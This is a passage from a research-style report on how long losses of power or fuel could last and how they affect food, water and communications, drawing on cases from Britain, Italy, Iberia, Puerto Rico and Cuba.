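| Britain, 2000 | About a week | Not measured; many trucks kept running | Some limits on bread and milk late in the week | Protesters withdrew |
| Malawi, 2026 | Unresolved on 19 November | Not measured; reported limit of 20 litres a day | No date for any shortage | Had not ended |
| Crimea, 2026 | Several weeks by 30 June | Not measured; 20 litres per QR code | Some closed or empty by 25 June | Had not ended |
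| Southern Italy, 2026 | 12–23 October | 56% of Eni's stations in Apulia dry after 3 days; almost all stations in Naples by 22 October | First gaps after 4 days; some shops half stocked after 8 | Aid, concessions and police action |

### Why the shops did not empty completely

The timelines for fuel roughly match the Italian evidence, but those for food look too fast. McKinnon expected most groceries to be gone after five days, yet some of the worst-hit shops in Campania still had half their stock on the eighth day of the disruption. The main reason for the difference is that every truck stops in his scenario, and no protest has come close to stopping them all. If half of deliveries continued and people bought at their normal rate, New York's 4.5 days of stock would last nine days. By the ninth day, the British blockades were over and the Italian ones were nearly over.

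It also matters which trucks keep running. Supermarkets account for only about 4% of British truck traffic, so a government could keep most shops open, at least for a while, if it could protect a small share of journeys. The 4% does not include all the trucks that supply farms, mills and packaging plants. In 2000, the British government reserved some filling stations for essential users. In Italy, protesters let medicines through, and organisers in Calabria promised to do the same for emergency vehicles. A ration of 20 litres also helps, since the average British car in McKinnon's study would have run on it for almost five days.

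People also found other ways to move goods and get around. Some Italian hauliers avoided the blocked roads by driving through Naples, and shippers sent goods for the islands of Ischia and Procida through another port. Bari and Brindisi airports advised airlines to refuel outside Apulia. In Sevastopol, people walked or cycled to work. Most of the Italian workarounds depended on a nearby road, port or fuel depot that still functioned, and a national stoppage would leave far fewer of those.

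Vans could carry some of the freight that trucks normally carry, but not much. Britain had 5.6 times as many vans as trucks, but the vans carried only 5% as much by weight. If they carried only food, they might supply a useful part of what supermarkets need, but this would require many more drivers, and most vans have no refrigeration.

The truck studies looked at how fast shops would empty and didn't count the food people keep at home. Most British households report having three days of ready-to-eat food, which would cover much of a week like that of the September 2000 fuel protests. McKinnon, too, expected poorer families and elderly people to suffer most, especially in cities.

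The British and Italian episodes were also short because they were caused by protests that could be settled or cleared. The protesters wanted cheaper fuel, and the Italian government could offer money and use police to clear the roads. Malawi and Crimea had no such protest to settle, and their shortages lasted longer, while Cuba's have lasted much longer still. A tax credit would not end a power cut either. The cut would last until engineers had repaired and restarted the grid, and until then many filling stations would be unable to pump the fuel they had.

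## What fails, and in what order, when the power goes out?

Filling station pumps, tills, factory machines and port cranes stop immediately if they have no generator. Other services continue for hours or days on batteries, stored diesel or water from tanks on high ground. The sequence of failures matters because a warehouse with full power is of little use if shops can't send it orders.

*Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010), from the German parliament's technology-assessment office, is one of the most detailed studies of the order in which services fail. It describes a blackout that covers several German states and lasts at least two weeks. Earlier outages had lasted a few days at most, so much of the account is informed judgement. The backup times below come mainly from this study, with newer figures for phone masts, data centres and homes.

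| Service | Usual backup | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Filling-station pumps | Usually none | Stop at once |
| Tills and card terminals | Varies; some shops have generators | Stop at once without one |
| Food factories | Often too little to keep working | Most stop at once |
| Mobile phone masts | Batteries; diesel generators at critical sites | About 30 minutes at small sites, 2–8 hours at others |
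| Water pumping | Tanks, reservoirs and some generators | Often a few hours |
| Data centres | Batteries and diesel generators | Probably 12 hours or more |
| Fridges and freezers at home | A closed door | 12–24 hours for a fridge, 24–48 for a freezer |
| Livestock farms | Diesel generators | About 24 hours |
| Food warehouses | Diesel generators | Rarely more than 2 days without refuelling |

### The first hours

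Banks could keep settling payments with each other for a long time, according to Petermann and colleagues, because they have emergency power and can move the work to an unaffected area. Customers would lose their connection to the banks much sooner. Card terminals, which need power and a phone or internet line, would stop working, as would cash machines, so people could spend only the cash they already had. Many of the bank branches that stayed open at first would close after several days.

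Shops might therefore close with plenty of food inside. *The Impact of Climate Change on the Food System in Toronto* (Zeuli, Nijhuis and colleagues, 2018) drew on interviews with 49 people and a workshop with 23 more. It reports that most food shops close during power cuts because they lose refrigeration and their payment and ordering systems. Yet shops in Toronto may hold about three days of fresh food and up to 17 days of food overall. Experts disagreed about how many of the city's shops had generators, and nobody had data.

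Further back in the supply chain, most food factories would stop immediately, according to the German study. In Toronto, most poultry and egg processors probably have generators, but nobody knows how many dairies and bakeries do. Electric trains would stop where they are, and ports could not load or unload ships. Goods would pile up there, delaying deliveries to customers elsewhere in Europe.

### The Iberian blackout

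Much of the evidence on phones comes from the blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. The first power stations disconnected at 12:32, and the collapse took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control and power stations that disconnected. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

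Small phone masts with little battery began to shut down within 30 minutes, and larger ones followed as their four to six hours of battery ran out, according to TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience*. In Portugal, base-station batteries last between two and eight hours, and some critical sites also have diesel generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*.

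GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* reports that the share of Portuguese mobile users with no service rose from under 0.1% to over 10% within two hours, and passed one in three that evening. The network-testing company Ookla found that more than half of users in large parts of Spain had no signal at the peak. Petermann and colleagues had expected mobile networks to be overloaded within minutes. The Iberian figures don't settle whether they were right, because users who had a signal but couldn't get a call through would not count as having lost service.

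Batteries made a large difference. Customers of Vodafone Spain were half as likely to lose service as those of its main rivals. In Portugal, the operator MEO had widespread battery backup and coped much better than Digi, a newer network. Up to 90% of Digi's subscribers had no coverage for more than 24 hours (The Portugal News, 2025), at least twice as long as the blackout lasted. Calls to the emergency number 112 were also severely restricted on fixed lines (Lusa, *Portugal*, 2025), but they worked where at least one mobile network was available.

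Data centres held up better than masts. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how grid failures affect the internet, assumes that data centres have at least 12 hours of backup power, because operators do not publish the real figures. The blackout lasted longer than that, yet eight operators kept their Iberian data centres running. Either they had more than 12 hours of fuel, or their local supply came back before the rest of the grid. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic through the main points where networks connect fell by up to 70% but never stopped.

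A supermarket's ordering system could therefore be running in a data centre while its shops could not reach it. Card payments had the same weakness, and Euronews (2025) reported that millions of people could not pay by card. The network data don't show how many food shops closed or how much chilled food they threw away.

The blackout also ended too early to test the later parts of the German sequence. Sixteen hours is less than a farm generator's usual day of fuel, and well within the time a closed freezer stays cold. Engadget's *Spain will require carriers to keep mobile networks live during power outages* reports that the government intends to make mobile operators keep service running for at least four hours in a blackout, starting with half the population. El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026) reports that the decree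 was close to approval in late October. Four hours would be enough for most local faults, but is only a quarter of the time Spain took to restore its grid.

### The first two days

Under Toronto's public health guidelines, food can be kept for 12 to 24 hours in a closed home fridge and 24 to 48 hours in a freezer. Families would do best to eat the chilled food first, then the frozen food, then the tins. Many would eat quite well on the first day because they would be trying to finish food before it spoiled.

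German rules require livestock farms to have emergency power for the equipment that keeps animals alive, but the fuel usually lasts about 24 hours. After that, people would have to provide feed, water and fresh air by hand. A farmer might manage this for a few cows, but not for a shed of several thousand pigs or chickens, which often would not survive the first few hours without ventilation. Dairy cows that go unmilked because the machines have stopped can develop mastitis, an udder infection that may kill them. These losses would reduce supplies of meat, milk and eggs for months after the power returned, since farmers need time to raise new animals.

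Warehouses are harder to judge because the German and Canadian evidence seems to conflict. Petermann and colleagues write that German food warehouses hold very large stocks, mostly frozen, but that very few could run on emergency power for more than two days. Experts in Toronto said that most supermarket distribution centres have generators able to run the whole building and all its equipment. Both could be true, because the Toronto finding covers how much of the building a generator can power but not how long the fuel on site would last. Diesel generators there, as elsewhere, depend on fuel delivered by truck.

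Smaller distributors are less likely to have good backup. The Ontario Food Terminal, a wholesale market that handles 35–40% of the produce sold in Toronto, depended on a single transformer station and had no permanent generator. When an ice storm cut its power for 72 hours in December 2013, it could not sell produce. The winter weather kept the stored food cold, but much of it would probably have spoiled in July.

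Staff can take orders by hand, but this takes far longer. With the phones down as well, warehouse staff would not know which shops were open or what they needed. They could send every shop the same load as last week, which would be wasteful but better than leaving the food where it was. Petermann and colleagues expected communication between head offices, warehouses and shops to be so poor that food distribution would be very unsatisfactory even if the authorities made a great effort.

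### Why diesel becomes the common limit

After the first day or two, most batteries are flat, and much of what still works depends on diesel generators. Hospitals, waterworks, emergency control rooms, phone exchanges, prisons, farms and food warehouses all need more fuel at about the same time. The trucks that bring it also run on diesel, so the shortage that stops food deliveries can stop fuel deliveries too.

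The quantities are not necessarily large. Suppose a food warehouse uses 500 kilowatts on average, and its generator burns 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a fairly typical rate:

500 kW × 24 hours × 0.27 litres = 3,240 litres a day

One British tanker load of 28,000 litres would run this warehouse for more than eight days. If all 131 distribution centres that supply British supermarkets burned fuel at the same rate, they would need about 15 tanker loads a day, which a country with fuel reserves could easily spare.

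Getting fuel to every generator is much harder. Portugal had 13,089 5G base stations at the end of 2024, according to figures INESC TEC cites. If each had a generator that needed refuelling daily, and one crew could refuel ten a day, the job would take about 1,300 crews. Most sites have only batteries, which last a few hours, so someone would also have to bring them generators.

Germany's legally required oil reserves are large enough for a long blackout, according to Petermann and colleagues. Much of the fuel is in tanks above ground, so workers could fill tanker trucks by gravity, without electric pumps. But the researchers doubted that the authorities could deliver it where it was needed in time. Officials would have to find enough tankers, agree on who was responsible and decide which sites came first, with poor communications. Some sites would get the wrong amount or nothing.

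A hospital or warehouse can sign a contract for emergency fuel, but the supplier may have promised the same tankers to many customers. In a national power cut, all of these customers would call, rather than just a few as in a local one, and Petermann and colleagues thought that suppliers would hardly be able to deliver. Generators that burn natural gas from a pipeline don't need truck deliveries as long as the gas keeps flowing, and some food businesses in Toronto may have them.

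Sites can also make their fuel last longer by using less power. A frozen-food store might run its cooling for only part of the day, because a large mass of frozen food warms slowly, but a pig farm cannot do the same with its fans.

Recent official advice reflects some of these problems. Germany's civil protection office updated its guidance in 2024 to recommend a mix of renewables, batteries, fuel cells and small local grids, according to Kyllmann's *German disaster assistance office bets on renewables, batteries, microgrids for blackout protection* (2024). In Portugal, a parliamentary working group wants critical sites to have at least 72 hours of backup, food retailers to count as critical infrastructure, and the limits on fuel storage to be reviewed, according to Lisboeta News' *Blackout* (2026). Seventy-two hours is several times the length of the 2025 blackout, but the US Department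 of Homeland Security begins to call an interruption long-term at that point, according to UNDRR's *Power Outage/ or Blackout*. Even sites that met this standard would therefore need fuel early in a long outage.

### Why water can become dangerous before food

Most adults can survive for weeks without food but only a few days without water, and the taps may run dry before the shops run out of food. Waterworks use electric pumps to raise water from the ground, treat it and push it through the pipes. Without the pumps, water reaches only homes that lie below the source, and in smaller amounts. Petermann and colleagues found that the stored water and emergency power at many German waterworks would cover an interruption of a few hours at most. According to the National Academies, some large pumps in the United States have no generators of their own because of their size, and tanks that feed the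 pipes by gravity can run down after a few hours.

People in tall buildings would lose water first. In Toronto, taps above the sixth or seventh floor would probably stop working in any power cut, because booster pumps lift the water that high. High-rise flats make up 44% of the city's occupied homes, and most such buildings need to have only enough backup power to run the lifts for two hours. At three litres per person for drinking and simple cooking, a family of four would have to carry 12 kg of water up the stairs each day, as well as food. This would be very hard for many of the city's older residents, 39% of whom live in high-rise flats.

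A lack of water also spreads disease. People cannot flush toilets or wash properly, and sewers may block because too little water runs through them. Sewage works usually have generators, but if these fail, operators have to release untreated sewage into rivers. Petermann and colleagues also expected more fires as people tried to cook and to heat and light their homes without electricity, and firefighters would have less water to put them out. UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, warns that using stoves and burners indoors can also cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

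Germany has about 5,200 emergency wells, or roughly one for every 16,000 people. Each well would have to supply 2,000 litres an hour around the clock to give everyone three litres a day. That may be feasible for a good well with a pump and a generator, but people would have to queue and carry the water home, and many live far from a well. Waterworks with some emergency power could also provide a reduced supply, or lower-quality water that people would have to disinfect themselves.

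How quickly water fails depends on the place. After Typhoon Faxai in Japan, only about one household lost drinking water for every seven that lost power. Most waterworks there evidently kept running, perhaps because they had generators and could get fuel from outside the affected area. A national blackout would make those deliveries much less certain. The German study predicted a health catastrophe by the end of the first week at the latest, partly because hospitals and pharmacies would run out of supplies. A person who had eaten nothing since the blackout began would be very hungry by then but would probably not have starved to death.

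### Lost power and lost deliveries after Hurricane Harvey

Five to eight months after Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in August 2017, Nathanael Rosenheim and colleagues surveyed owners and managers of food shops in three counties. Each day without electricity added 0.4 days of closure and 1.2 days of shorter hours, according to the American Planning Association's *Predicting Grocery Access After a Hurricane*. A day without water only shortened hours. Supply chain disruptions added nearly eight days without fresh dairy or bread.

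At these rates, a five-day power cut would add two days of closure and six days of shorter hours. Some shops therefore seem to have kept shorter hours even after the power was back. A power cut would have to last 20 days to add eight days of closure. Closure is only roughly comparable to running out of bread or milk, because a shop without them can still sell rice and tins.

Still, the survey suggests that many shops could open without mains power sooner than Toronto's experts expected, and that deliveries were the bigger problem for fresh food. A study of closures and property damage alone would have missed nearly two weeks of limited access to fresh food. Reduced opening hours lasted longer at large supermarkets than at small shops. In food deserts (poor areas with few supermarkets), shops stayed closed longer but had fresh bread and dairy 1.6 days sooner than shops elsewhere.

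The survey relies on what managers remembered months later, and it may have missed some shops that closed for good. Harvey also flooded roads and buildings, so the loss of power did not cause all of the missed deliveries. More importantly, the rest of the country still had power. Bakeries, dairies and fuel depots outside the storm area could send supplies as soon as the roads were open, and a shop with a generator could probably buy diesel for it.

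A national blackout would darken the shops and also stop many of the bakeries, dairies and warehouses that supply them. The 0.4 days of closure per day would then be far too low a measure of the outage's effect on people's food. If engineers could restore power to only a few places at first, reconnecting fuel depots, waterworks, bakeries and warehouses would probably do more to keep people fed than reconnecting shops. Shop staff can sell bread by daylight for cash, as long as someone has baked and delivered it.

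## How long could a wide loss of power or fuel last?

The length of a blackout affects the food supply more than its cause does. The cause matters mainly because it determines how much equipment engineers must replace. An outage of a few days would spoil chilled food and empty many shops. One of several weeks would use up most warehouse stocks, and one that lasted through the next planting season would reduce the harvest too.

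The cause also affects how far the outage spreads, and therefore whether anyone nearby can send food, diesel and repair crews. The durations vary widely:

| Cause | Longest or best-known case | Estimates for a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Grid collapse with little damage | 12–19 hours in Spain, Portugal and Chile; about 6 days in Cuba | Usually under 3 days |
| Storm damage | Over 3 weeks in Jamaica; about 11 months in Puerto Rico | Weeks to months |
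| Cyberattack | Several hours in Ukraine | No reliable upper limit |
| Geomagnetic storm | About 9 hours in Quebec | From hours or days to 2 years or more |
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) | None on a modern national grid | Days to years |
| Extreme pandemic | No wide blackout so far | No firm estimate |
| Fuel import cut-off | Repeated blackouts in Cuba | As long as the cut-off, once reserves run out |

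### Restarting an undamaged grid

Most wide blackouts are short because little equipment is damaged. When voltage or frequency goes out of range, automatic devices disconnect lines and power stations to protect them. If the equipment survives, operators generally restore the grid within three days and often much sooner, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), a review by the US Congress's audit office.

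Grid operators can't switch everything back on at once after a wide blackout, because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. A black start, or restart without outside power, begins with the few stations that can start alone, such as some hydroelectric dams. Each one supplies a larger station and some nearby customers, forming a small working section of the grid called an island. Supply and demand must match at every moment, so operators add customers in blocks. If they add too many at once, the island can black out again. Operators can join two islands once they are running in step.

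Three hours after the Iberian blackout of April 2025 began, Spain had eight such islands, although some of the first attempts had failed, according to Power Peak Digest. Power from France and Morocco sped up the restart, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026). The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had every substation live by 4:00 the next morning and had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00, more than 18 hours after the collapse. Chile took about as long to recover when it lost power in February 2025.

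If all of Europe lost power, Spain could not draw on the French grid, and the restart would probably take longer, though nobody has had to attempt one on that scale. Cuba's grid, which has no links to other countries, collapsed four times over one weekend in October 2024, and the outage lasted about six days, according to Digital Substation's *Cuba's National Grid Collapses Again*. Cuba was already short of fuel and working power stations, so a richer country with sound equipment would probably recover sooner.

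### Broken lines and lost transformers

Storms break poles and wires, which crews have to repair one stretch at a time. After Storm Éowyn hit Ireland in January 2025, 768,000 customers lost power, and 39,000 were still without it a week after repairs began. The network needed 3,000 new poles and about 900 km of new cable. In Jamaica, Hurricane Melissa cut power to more than 530,000 people in October 2025. Impassable roads delayed the crews, and some outages lasted over three weeks. Puerto Rico needed about 11 months to reconnect nearly everyone after Hurricane Maria in 2017.

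Utilities keep spare poles and cable, and can borrow more. Large power transformers are much harder to replace. They raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers, and manufacturers often build them to order for a particular site. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) gives a production time of 12 to 24 months.

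Buyers now often wait longer than that. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by the US advisory council NIAC, reported waits of two to four years, up from months as recently as 2020. By mid-2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. An industry survey in IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) found waits of up to four years, and ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) gave the same figure for high-capacity units in May 2026.

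Much of this time is presumably spent in a queue, and a government could move emergency orders ahead of those for new data centres. One broker told POWER Magazine that there was no real shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. He was selling transformers, so he had an incentive to play down the shortage.

That would help a country that had lost five transformers more than one that had lost 300. If the second country could obtain 100 a year, the last would arrive after three years, even with no other customers in the queue. Factories could not expand quickly either. An executive at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy, quoted in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), said that some of the machines needed to make transformers take two to four years to obtain. In a worldwide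 blackout, the factories would also have no power.

Even if replacement transformers took three years to arrive, not everyone would be without power for that long. Grids have spare capacity, and losing a few of the largest transformers would rarely threaten the wider system, according to *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System* (2012) by NERC, the body that sets North American grid standards. When a transformer failed in New Zealand during a solar storm in 2001, engineers replaced it with a spare within hours. After heavier losses, operators could ration the remaining power to a few hours a day in each district, and a bakery or waterworks could still get a great deal done in six hours.

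### The dispute over geomagnetic storms

Researchers disagree most about solar storms. The Sun sometimes throws out a cloud of charged particles that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives slowly varying currents through long power lines and into transformers via their ground connections. These currents magnetise the transformers' iron cores beyond their limit during half of each cycle of the ordinary alternating current.

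An overloaded core heats nearby parts of the transformer, which can ruin the insulation or melt the windings. It also draws more reactive power, which supports voltage but does no useful work, and distorts the current so that protective devices may disconnect equipment by mistake. NERC expects restoration to take hours to days if the voltage collapses before the transformers overheat, but it would take months or longer if many transformers burn out. The dispute is about which outcome is more likely, and on what scale.

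The main study of the damage is Kappenman's *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid* (2010), written for a national laboratory. Kappenman started from a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey that overheated in the storm of March 1989. In a simulated storm of a size expected once in 30 years, about 216 of the roughly 2,000 extra-high-voltage transformers in the United States might receive more exposure than the Salem unit had. Kappenman also considered the variety of transformer designs in the north-eastern United States a serious obstacle to sharing spares.

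Some estimates of how long a severe solar storm could cut power run to years. Joseph McClelland, a US energy regulator, told Congress that a repeat of the 1921 solar storm could damage or destroy well over 300 transformers and leave 130 million people without power for years, as quoted in The Electricity Forum's *This Week's Solar Flare Illuminates the Grid's Vulnerability*. The insurance market Lloyd's (2013) estimated that an extreme storm would put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of an outage lasting between 16 days and two years. GiveWell's *Geomagnetic Storms* describes Kappenman's worst case as a worldwide outage that would take years to repair.

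But solar storms have done little of this so far. GAO counted 22 extreme solar storms between 1933 and 2017. Since 1932, only four storms of any strength had damaged transformers or caused a large loss of power anywhere, and only the one in March 1989 had caused a large-scale blackout. That storm brought down Quebec's grid in 92 seconds, cutting off about 6 million customers. Half had power again in about seven hours, and most had it in nine.

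Three transformers in Quebec failed because of a voltage surge during the collapse, not slow heating. The strongest disturbance measured in Ottawa arrived while the grid was down and did it no further harm. An early collapse may therefore spare some transformers.

Heat did damage transformers elsewhere, including two in Britain in 1989 and possibly as many as 15 in South Africa and Namibia in 2003. None of those failures cut off any customers, and engineers did not find the African damage for more than two weeks. Some of the damaged units may have been unusually prone to failure. A manufacturer and Quebec's utility tested one of the utility's transformer designs with a strong simulated current for an hour and concluded that heat was not a major concern for that design. A transformer that receives more current than the Salem transformer did will therefore not necessarily fail.

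NERC's task force rejected the forecast of mass transformer failures and considered voltage collapse far more likely, though it accepted that some older transformers could be damaged. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, was not convinced that the worst case was plausible. Reviewers at two national laboratories also questioned the findings or design of the contractor's study behind some of the more pessimistic forecasts. Unlike the other critics, the NERC task force had a stake in the question, because it was industry-led and utilities would have to buy much of the protective equipment.

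More recent modelling also suggests less damage. In *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid*, Verma, Bor and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that a storm expected once in 250 years would overheat transformers and cut off power to 5.1 million Americans. That is about 1.5% of the population, compared with nearly 40% in McClelland's forecast. Using their own model, they estimate that up to 535,000 people in Virginia, about 6% of the state, would be at risk. The risk varies by location, partly because hard, resistive rock under the Appalachians strengthens the electric field at the surface.

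Both estimates leave out voltage collapse and cascading failures, so many more people might initially lose power. The Virginia study also assumes that a replacement transformer takes 365 days to arrive, which is optimistic in the current market unless manufacturers fill emergency orders first.

The historical record also has a large gap, because the Carrington storm of 1859 came before there were any power grids. According to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025), a storm of that kind could produce electric fields more than twice as strong as those of 1989, and could affect places much further south than usual. Waggel, an official at the US energy regulator, concluded in *Addressing Space Weather Impacts on the US Electric Grid* that the available information could not show whether damage, collapse or both would be most likely.

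The evidence now suggests that most people would be without power for hours or days, and that places that lose several transformers would be without it for much longer. An outage of a year or more across a whole country looks unlikely, but nobody can rule it out for a storm stronger than any that has hit a modern grid.

### Cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses

The first power cut that officials attributed to a cyberattack, in Ukraine in December 2015, affected about 225,000 customers for several hours. Moersdorf and colleagues describe attacks so far as relatively limited in scope, but worry that more capable groups could do much more. An attack that only switched equipment off might cause an outage like an ordinary grid collapse, but if it damaged equipment, repairs would take as long as they do after any other damage. The short outages so far are therefore weak evidence of how long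 one could last.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is expected to increase the threat of cyberattacks, according to official assessments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make cyber intrusions more effective and more frequent over the next two years. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which some 30 governments support, found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations. It left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. AI models have improved considerably since then. Neither assessment estimates how long a blackout caused by a cyberattack would last.

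There is even less evidence about HEMP, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Moersdorf and colleagues write that one explosion could affect the entire mainland United States, and that the loss of custom-built transformers would make recovery difficult. In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, expected a regional blackout rather than a national one, without immediate widespread damage to large transformers. Both assessments rely on models and component tests, because no modern national grid has been through such an event.

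### Pandemics and fuel cut-offs

A pandemic would leave the equipment intact but could keep away the people who run it. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which illness, fear and quarantine keep utility staff at home. Small faults go unrepaired for weeks, and eventually the grid shuts down with too few workers to restart it. The outage might last until enough people were willing and able to return, though soldiers could fill some posts.

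COVID-19 came nowhere near causing a wide loss of power. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Canada's grid had no major disruption, partly because utilities had planned for absent staff. Demand in Ontario also fell by about 10%. Moersdorf and colleagues think a pandemic would have to be considerably deadlier to bring down the grid.

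The length of a fuel cut-off depends more on politics and money than on engineering. Reserves give countries time to respond, and most oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. For a country that imports all its oil, a 90-day stock would last 180 days at half the normal use and almost a year at a quarter. But some of the stock is crude oil, which must be refined before trucks can use it.

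A fuel shortage can cause repeated blackouts, as it did in Cuba in 2026. One nationwide blackout in March lasted about 29 hours, according to Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, who attribute it to the shortage. Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Cuba begins to restore power after third nationwide collapse* that the whole grid had collapsed three times that month by 22 March. Engineers could restart the grid each time but could not supply the missing fuel. Three such blackouts in a month may harm food shops more than one of the same total length, because each can spoil a new delivery of chilled food.

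### What repair crews need

All these repair times hold only if crews have diesel for their trucks, usable roads, spare parts, and a way to talk to the control room. Phone masts may run out of battery before the grid is back, as many did in Portugal, so operators need communications that don't depend on the public network. In Denkenberger and colleagues' scenario, the blackout stops fuel production and transport, so crews can no longer get the parts they need to restore power.

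Shortages of food and water could also limit repairs, because workers who have to queue for water or search for food for their children may not come to work. But feeding all grid workers would take only about 0.4% of the world's food, even with three family members each. The International Energy Agency estimates that around 8 million people, about one in a thousand, build, maintain and operate the world's grids. Governments could shorten the outage by reserving food and diesel for these workers early.

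## What happened to food in places that lost power or fuel for months?

Few modern societies have gone without most of their power or fuel for months. Venezuela's worst blackouts of 2019 lasted only days. Two of the longest cases are Puerto Rico and Cuba. Puerto Rico lost its grid to Hurricane Maria in September 2017, but ships and aircraft kept bringing food and diesel from the mainland United States. Cuba lost most of its imported oil in January 2026 and was still short of fuel in December.

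Both places had problems besides the loss of power or fuel. Hurricane Maria wrecked roads, buildings and crops as well as power lines. Cuba was already short of food, and US sanctions have disrupted its banking and shipping as well as its oil supply.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Puerto Rican households had no electricity for an average of 84 of the 102 days between Hurricane Maria and the end of 2017, and no running water for 68, according to *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018). The last customers waited about 11 months for power. The port of San Juan reopened within days, but containers piled up there at first for lack of drivers, diesel and clear roads.

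Evidence on why people went short of food is thin. Mark, de Angel Sola and colleagues (2024), in *Post-disaster food insecurity*, emailed a questionnaire to people who had taken part in earlier studies at a San Juan research unit. Only 22 answered, two years after the storm, and most lived in or near the capital. Thirteen said that their household had limited or no access to food because of the hurricane. They could give several reasons:

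| Reason | Respondents, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Local grocery shop closed | 9 |
| Certain foods missing from shops | 7 |
| Other reasons | 7 |
| Lost income | 5 |
| No transport | 3 |

All 13 went short of protein foods and nine of them also lacked dairy products, but only three lacked grains. Rice and bread therefore seem to have been easier to get than foods that usually have to be kept cold, although the survey did not ask about refrigeration. Some of the nine people who called themselves food secure had also gone without certain foods, generally for a shorter time.

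The survey cannot show how much hunger the storm caused. Even if the 22 people had been a random sample, the true share of food-insecure households could have been from about 39% to 77%. Mark and colleagues cite estimates that 30–60% of Puerto Ricans were food insecure before Maria, so the ranges largely overlap. People who had gone hungry may also have been more likely to reply.

Deaths are better documented. The government first counted 64, because it included only those that officials had certified as storm-related. Researchers then estimated excess deaths by comparing all deaths after the storm with the number expected without it.

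Santos-Lozada and Howard (2018) compared registered deaths with those in the same months of earlier years. A team led by George Washington University also used death registrations, but adjusted for age, season and the roughly 8% of residents who left the island (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018). A smaller population would normally have fewer deaths, so accounting for the departures raises the estimated excess. Kishore and colleagues instead surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died.

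| Study | Period | Excess deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | September–December 2017 | 1,139 | Not given |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues | September 2017–February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |
| Kishore and colleagues | 20 September–31 December 2017 | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |

The household survey's estimate of 4,645 deaths has a very wide range because the survey recorded only a few dozen deaths, so it does not really contradict the lower estimates. The survey also missed people who lived alone and died, and adjusting for them raises the estimate above 5,000, the toll that Mark and colleagues quote. The government adopted 2,975 as its official figure in August 2018.

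None of the three studies attributes the extra deaths to hunger. In the household survey, families blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care, for example when patients could not get medicine or run breathing equipment. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found that the risk of death stayed high longest among older men and people in the poorest municipalities.

The death rate was also far below that of a famine. Kishore and colleagues estimated 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year after the storm, or about 0.4 per 10,000 a day. A Famine classification requires, among other conditions, at least two deaths per 10,000 people a day.

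### Cuba's fuel shortage in 2026

Cuba needs about 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces around 40% of that itself, according to ACAPS (2026), a non-profit group that analyses humanitarian crises. Venezuela provided 61% of Cuba's oil imports in 2025 and Mexico 25%. Venezuelan shipments stopped on 3 January 2026, when the United States seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The United States then threatened tariffs on any country that sold oil to Cuba, and Mexico suspended its shipments by the end of the month. Mexico's president called the suspension a sovereign decision.

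The loss of these two suppliers removed about half of the oil Cuba needed:

0.86 × 60,000 barrels = 51,600 barrels a day

In practice the shortage was worse, because no fuel shipment arrived for three months, according to the Associated Press's *Cuba quantifies impact of US oil blockade on children's health* (2026). Cuba's own crude is mostly heavy oil that it burns in power stations, so trucks and tractors depended on imports even more than the grid did.

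| Date in 2026 | Fuel and power | Food |
|---|---|---|
| January | Venezuelan and Mexican oil shipments stop | |
| 13 February | | The UN warns of severe effects on food distribution |
| March | The national grid collapses three times; a Russian tanker docks on the 31st | The UN's food agency warns that availability and access are declining |
| Early April | Power cuts last 12–20 hours a day | Lack of fuel disrupts planting |
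| Mid-May to mid-June | Reserves run very low; cuts often exceed 20 hours a day | Prices are up 18%; bread supply is about half its earlier level |
| July | The grid collapses three times; new US sanctions cover energy companies | |
| August | The grid collapses again | Eight in ten people say in a survey that they have skipped at least one meal a day |
| September | The grid collapses on the 18th | Annual inflation reaches 28% |
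| October–November | Energy restrictions continue | Soup kitchens cannot feed everyone who comes |

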